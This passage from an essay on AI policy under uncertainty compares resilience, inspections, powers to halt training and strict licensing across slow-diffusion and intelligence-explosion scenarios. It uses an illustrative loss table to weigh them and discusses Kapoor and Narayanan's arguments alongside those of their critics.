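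For AI, the greater difficulty is that stacking scores forecasts against known outcomes. An analyst could score forecasts of benchmark results or of how many firms adopt AI, but the two main camps expect similar things over the next few years. Their scores would be close, so chance could decide the weights. The Forecasting Research Institute also leaves open how far we should trust a group's estimate of the risk by 2100 if it turns out to be right about AI in 2030.

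Stacking weights are not probabilities either. Giving the 70% model half the weight does not mean it has a 50% chance of being true. A government therefore couldn't check its own 5% threshold against the weight on an explosion model.

### Policies that are acceptable under each model

We can also look for a policy that does reasonably well whichever model is right. The table gives illustrative losses on a scale from 0 to 100. "Resilience" means improving society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. The last column shows how much worse each policy could turn out than the best policy for the situation we end up in.

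| Policy | Loss if AI spreads slowly | Loss if there is a fast explosion | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new policy | 10 | 100 | 75 |
| Resilience | 3 | 70 | 45 |
| Resilience, inspections and the power to halt training | 5 | 32 | 7 |
| Strict licensing of all capable AI models | 20 | 25 | 17 |

With these losses, supplementing resilience with inspections and the power to halt training is worthwhile if the probability of an explosion is above 5%, the threshold in Anna and Ben's example. Anna would therefore choose resilience alone, and Ben would add the precautions. Someone who refused to give any probability could still choose the third policy because it is never more than 7 points worse than the best one. This way of choosing suits a dispute in which one side distrusts probabilities.

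The two sides still need some agreement, because they may also dispute the losses. People who fear an intelligence explosion may think that resilience would hardly help against superintelligent AI. Narayanan and Kapoor may doubt that strict licensing would hold for long under either model.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* advocates resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks, along with policies that reduce uncertainty, instead of drastic measures. It responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts its view of jobs and the economy but not of safety, because AI systems acquire dangerous abilities that even their developers do not foresee.

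Kapoor and Narayanan agree that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, since an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to change its habits. The risk depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders. Tools that far outpace people at finding software vulnerabilities have been freely available for years, and defenders came to rely on them. The transition was rough, and for a time teenagers could bring down major websites. For biological weapons, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend measures such as better screening of synthetic DNA orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials, which would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

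They contrast this with trying to stop dangerous AI from spreading, which they call brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. Controls on nuclear weapons can work because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. To keep dangerous abilities out of circulation, governments would have to control more and more of what companies and researchers may release. A breakthrough that made training cheap could then defeat these controls and leave society with no other defenses prepared.

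RAND also recommends resilience as a hedge, but its reasons are economic and strategic competition. If the first countries or companies to develop advanced AI suffer serious disruption, others that adopt it later and manage the risks better could overtake them. Resilience therefore has some value to people who disagree about who will win the AI race, as well as to those who disagree about how dangerous AI is.

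Critics object that Narayanan and Kapoor, whose thesis describes only a median outcome, give too little weight to a fast explosion. *AI is not normal technology* grants that they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but argues that the important question is whether AI might transform human life more than any earlier technology. The median outcome does not show whether that might happen. Homeowners buy fire insurance even though most houses never burn down. In the table, resilience alone is the best policy for slow change, so anyone who planned only for the median would naturally choose it, but it leaves a loss of 70 if there is an explosion.

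Resilience also takes time. Kapoor and Narayanan say it requires new laws, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and that the US government is bad at all of this. A slow government can still catch up if AI changes society over decades, but most of the defences may not be ready if research accelerates within a few years. Government slowness is therefore a stronger objection to resilience under the explosion model.

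The value of delay also depends on which model of AI progress is right. Kapoor and Narayanan think restrictions could delay the spread of dangerous abilities by only a few months, so they conclude that governments should concentrate on preparing for those abilities to arrive. But if an intelligence explosion fits several years of progress into one, a system that people can control could be followed within months by one that they can't. This possibility supports being able to stop a particular training run much more than it supports permanent licensing of every capable model.

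The two sides disagree less about policy than the labels suggest. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that temporary restrictions might help, and that testing models before release could give defenders more time. They call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on harms that have not yet happened, restricts people not directly responsible for them, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. The power to halt training would be extraordinary in the first way and perhaps the second. A legislature could avoid the third by defining in advance what evidence would justify using that power. This would also partly answer Kapoor and Narayanan's worry that supporters of such powers never say where they would stop.
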